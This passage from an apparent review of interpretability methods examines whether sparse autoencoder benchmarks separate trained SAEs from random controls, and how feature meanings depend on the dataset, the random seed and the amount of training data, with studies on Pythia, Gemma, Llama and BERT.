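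Sparse probing accuracy changes little under these limits because probing and interpretability depend on when a feature is active. The encoder determines this, and it trains normally in both decoder controls. Only the frozen encoder makes the activation patterns random, and it does clearly worse. Its probing accuracy is 0.14 above guessing, compared with 0.22 for the trained SAE. Only about 30% of its features had an interpretability score above 0.7, though even that is surprisingly many for random activation patterns.

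### When small gaps mean little

A small gap between a control and a trained SAE can mean that the control is good, that the trained SAE is bad, or that the measure is too noisy to separate them.

An edit that changed nothing would ideally score 0.5 on causal editing, the average of 0 for the target fact and 1 for the others. In Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder SAE explained none of the variance and had a probing score of exactly 0.5, yet scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained SAE scored 0.527. At a later layer of Gemma-2-2B, the trained SAEs scored 0.51 and the controls between 0.49 and 0.51. The controls' scores aren't impressive in these cases, because even the trained SAEs barely beat an edit that changes nothing. The result for layer 12, where the trained SAE scored 0.72, is much better evidence that a partly random SAE can support edits.

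Korznikov and colleagues also compared trained and frozen SAEs with Welch's t-test, using three training runs of each. The trained SAEs did significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction and in 41 of 60 comparisons of probing and editing. The two kinds of SAE may still differ in the other 19, since a test with three runs per group can easily miss a real difference.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* measured the noise by scoring the same SAE five times with different random seeds. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a difference in one-feature probing between two single evaluations was reliable only if it was at least 0.035. The gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is smaller than that, although averaging over several runs would reduce the noise. For interpretability, the threshold was 0.016, so the trained SAE's lead of 0.02 or 0.03 may be real if the noise is similar in the two studies.

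Two other measures in the same collection failed more obviously. They remove features and check whether the right classifier gets worse, and their scores fell as SAEs trained for longer, at least at some settings. Anyone who relied on them would prefer an untrained SAE to a trained one. This supports Korznikov and colleagues' criticism of the measures without using frozen controls.

Further evidence comes from artificial activations, where the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues mixed 3,200 features into 100 dimensions, with some features far more common than others. Four types of SAE each explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while TopK recovered 43%. The missed features were mostly rare. The rarest was active in about three samples per million, so learning it would have improved reconstruction by almost nothing. An SAE can therefore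 reconstruct activations well and still miss most of the features, which is a problem if the unsuspected concept a researcher wants to discover is rare.

### SAEs on untrained language models

Another control keeps the SAE intact and randomises the language model. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with several alternatives:

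- the same model before any training
- a model with every weight replaced by random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the originals
- the same random model, but with the trained vectors that represent each token at the input and output
- a trained model that receives fresh noise instead of a token's usual vector, so the same word looks different every time

A language model wrote descriptions of 100 features per SAE and used them to pick out passages where each feature was active. In many settings, it did about as well for the random models as for the trained ones. It did no better than chance for the model that received noise.

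The features from random models aren't necessarily spurious. A random network still gives the word "the" a consistent set of activations, so an SAE can find a feature for "the" and another language model can describe it perfectly. Suppose the input is a sparse sum of directions, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ holds the few nonzero weights. Multiplying by any random matrix $M$ gives

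$$Mx = (MD)z,$$

which has different directions but the same sparse weights. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that the sparse structure could survive these too. Image classifiers had provided a similar warning, since linear probes could read digits better from an untrained network's activations than from the pixels.

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different words activated each feature. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of words, as one would expect if they represented more abstract ideas. In the random models, features in every layer tended to respond to one or a few words. The interpretability score did not capture this difference between the trained and random models.

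Two earlier results seem to contradict this study. Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. Heap and colleagues also saw a larger gap in their smallest models, so model size may explain the disagreement. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be as rare in the data as most words. If this explanation is right, the random control will be hardest to beat when the concepts of interest are easy to read from the input.

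An earlier version of the paper was titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. The new title makes a claim about the metrics instead, which fits the evidence better. Heap and colleagues say that SAEs may still capture more in trained models than in random ones.

### A neuron that changed meaning with the corpus

The problem of dataset dependence is older than SAEs. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied a language model that produces a vector of 768 numbers for each sentence. From 624,712 sentences in four collections, they looked at the ten that most activated each of several neurons. (Martin Wattenberg and Fernanda Viégas worked on both this paper and TCAV.)

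For neuron 221, the top sentences from a question-and-answer website were questions about the meaning of songs. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages described historical events and began with a date, and those from novels often described someone taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase. Any one collection alone would have suggested a clear, simple meaning for the neuron. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

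Random directions looked just as meaningful as neurons. Two people independently examined each set of ten sentences without knowing how it had been chosen.

| Ten sentences chosen by | Sets examined | Both people found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Highest activation of one neuron | 25 | 80% |
| Highest activation along a random direction | 33 | 82% |
| Random draw | 29 | 14% |

In AlexNet, by contrast, replacing the neurons with random mixtures reduced the number of detected concepts by 80%. But that test used a whole labelled dataset, while the BERT study used only the top ten sentences.

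The top sentences in a random direction can share a pattern because similar sentences have similar vectors. If one sentence about a song lies far out in some direction, others probably do too. People examining the top sentences then notice this cluster, which may have little to do with the direction. The collections also occupy different parts of the space, so the top sentences for the same direction come from a different cluster in each.

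Bolukbasi and colleagues found some directions with a consistent meaning. They divided the sentences in each of four collections into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from group to group. Within a single collection, 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four collections, though that is far more than chance would produce. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets.

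The automatic descriptions of SAE features also rely on highly activating passages, so they have the same risk. Predicting which new passages activate a feature is a stricter test than finding a pattern in ten examples. But if the new passages come from the same collection as the old ones, a description that holds only in that collection can still score well.

### The same data and a different start

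BERT's neurons stay the same whatever text is used to interpret them, but an SAE's features can differ between training runs even when the text is the same. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights.

They paired the two SAEs' features one to one, as Fel and colleagues did for image models, once by encoder vectors and once by decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both similarities were at least 0.7. By this standard, two SAEs with about 32,000 features each on Pythia-160M shared 42% of them, and two with about 131,000 each on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of one SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

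For the image model DINOv2, an average similarity of 0.5 could mean that half the features reappear or that all of them shift. In Pythia-160M, the similarities formed two groups, one high and one low, which suggests that only some features reappear. Those that didn't reappear could still have good descriptions. One, with a score of 0.91, responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language, while its nearest partner in the other SAE responded to punctuation and connecting words. A researcher who trained only one of these SAEs could therefore miss an interpretable concept present in the other.

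Overlap was lower for SAEs with larger dictionaries and for TopK SAEs, and higher with longer training and the older sparsity penalty. Earlier studies had reported over 90% overlap for smaller SAEs with that penalty.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* makes the disagreement look less serious, because it finds that the features that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction or to the model's predictions. These features mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, and as a group they tend to occupy the same low-dimensional parts of activation space in every run. Different SAEs may therefore be describing the same region with different directions, like the two dictionaries that both reconstructed the photographs of wheels and road. If so, the disagreement matters little for reconstructing activations, but it is still a problem for anyone who wants to name a single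 direction.

### Fewer tokens, different features

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on random samples of 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared each with an SAE trained on 500 million. The table shows the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's standard in Gemma-2-2B.

| Activations used | TopK-type SAE | Older type with a sparsity penalty |
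|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

The usual scores barely reflected this. Reconstruction with 5 million activations was already close to the full-data result, and the interpretability score sometimes fell as the data increased. In one matched pair, the small-data feature responded to medical words, especially about cancer, while the other responded to mathematical expressions and code.

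These percentages may overstate how reproducible the features are. In two of the three matched pairs Ghosh and colleagues print as examples, the feature has the same number in both SAEs. This would be extremely unlikely among thousands of features unless both SAEs had started from the same random weights. Paulo and Belrose raise a similar doubt about earlier work on Gemma Scope, because Gemma Scope's developers told them that every SAE in the collection had used the same seed.

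Data alone may also not explain the low overlap. Ghosh and colleagues write that each selected activation was used once and that the number of training steps was fixed, but with batches of 2,048, 5 million activations last for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000. If the smaller SAEs trained for fewer steps, the missing features may reflect less training as well as less data.

Ghosh and colleagues also tried picking training activations that were as far apart as possible instead of sampling them at random. This improved the interpretability score in 79% of comparisons but made reconstruction worse. With 5 million activations, the selected vectors were on average 29% longer than those in the full data, so the SAE was trained on an unusual sample. An SAE can therefore score higher on interpretability while being less representative of the model's activations.

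Their theorem explains why more data need not lead to one set of features. As the data grow, an SAE trained on a random fraction of the data will end up with the same features as one trained on all of it if training finds a best solution and every best solution contains the same features. The wheel and road example violates the last condition.

### What each control makes random

The random controls for TCAV and for language models replace different parts of the procedure, so a control that scores as well as the original supports a different conclusion in each case.

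| Control | What is random | What an equally good score would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random concept sets or shuffled labels (TCAV) | The examples that define the concept | The concept's effect on the class is not unusual |
| Random directions (BERT) | The direction | Patterns in the top sentences are not special to neurons |
| Frozen decoder (SAE) | What each feature adds to the reconstruction | The measure doesn't require learned decoder directions |
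| Frozen encoder (SAE) | What each feature responds to | The measure doesn't require learned activation patterns |
| Random weights (language model) | The network being explained | The measure doesn't require a trained network |

TCAV's test checks whether one concept matters to one class. The SAE controls check whether a measure can distinguish learned features from arbitrary ones, usually by comparing averages over many features. A trained SAE could have the same average interpretability as a frozen one and still contain a "rabbit" feature that the model uses to plan a rhyme, while an SAE that beat every control by a wide margin could still contain thousands of meaningless features. Korznikov and colleagues' results therefore can't show whether a particular feature is real. Similarly, the permutation test of Pfau and colleagues can't show whether TCAV scores in general are a good measure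 of importance.

To test a single feature, a researcher could compare its score with the scores of individual features from a frozen SAE. If 20% of the frozen SAE's features had a perfect interpretability score, no trained feature could have a p-value below about 0.2, however meaningful it was. TCAV has the same problem at layers where every score is 0 or 1. A researcher who picks the best feature also has to compare it with the best control, as with ACE's clusters.

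The controls also differ in how hard they are to beat. Random CAVs can only reflect chance differences between sets of pictures, whereas a frozen SAE still has half of its parts trained on 500 million real tokens, so it is closer to a weakened SAE than to a random baseline. This makes it a demanding control for reconstruction but a poor test of whether a feature's meaning arose by chance.

Randomising the network is a better control for interpretability scores than for TCAV scores, because an untrained image classifier has no learned effect of stripes to test. Heap and colleagues could calculate interpretability scores for random models because these scores don't use the model's output. For the same reason, a feature that scores well above the control may still have no effect on what the model writes.

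The problem carries over to SAEs for images. Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs for CLIP with completely untrained ones by looking at the images that activated rare features. Some trained features at two of the four layers were clearly more coherent, but many at the other two were ambiguous. They reported no scores for this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the tests on text.

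The analogy is closer for data dependence, except that SAEs trained on the same text can also learn different features because their random starting weights differ. Paulo and Belrose attribute this to the many local optima of the SAE's training objective. A standard linear classifier with a fixed penalty on its weights has one best solution for a given set of examples, so two researchers with the same pictures should get nearly the same CAV. The vectors for "bed" differed because the photographs came from different datasets, ADE20k and Pascal.

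None of these SAE studies directly repeats the ADE20k and Pascal comparison. That would require training SAEs on the same model with two kinds of text, such as novels and encyclopedia articles, and matching their features. Each kind of text would need several runs starting from different random weights, because two SAEs trained on the same novels might share less than half of their features.
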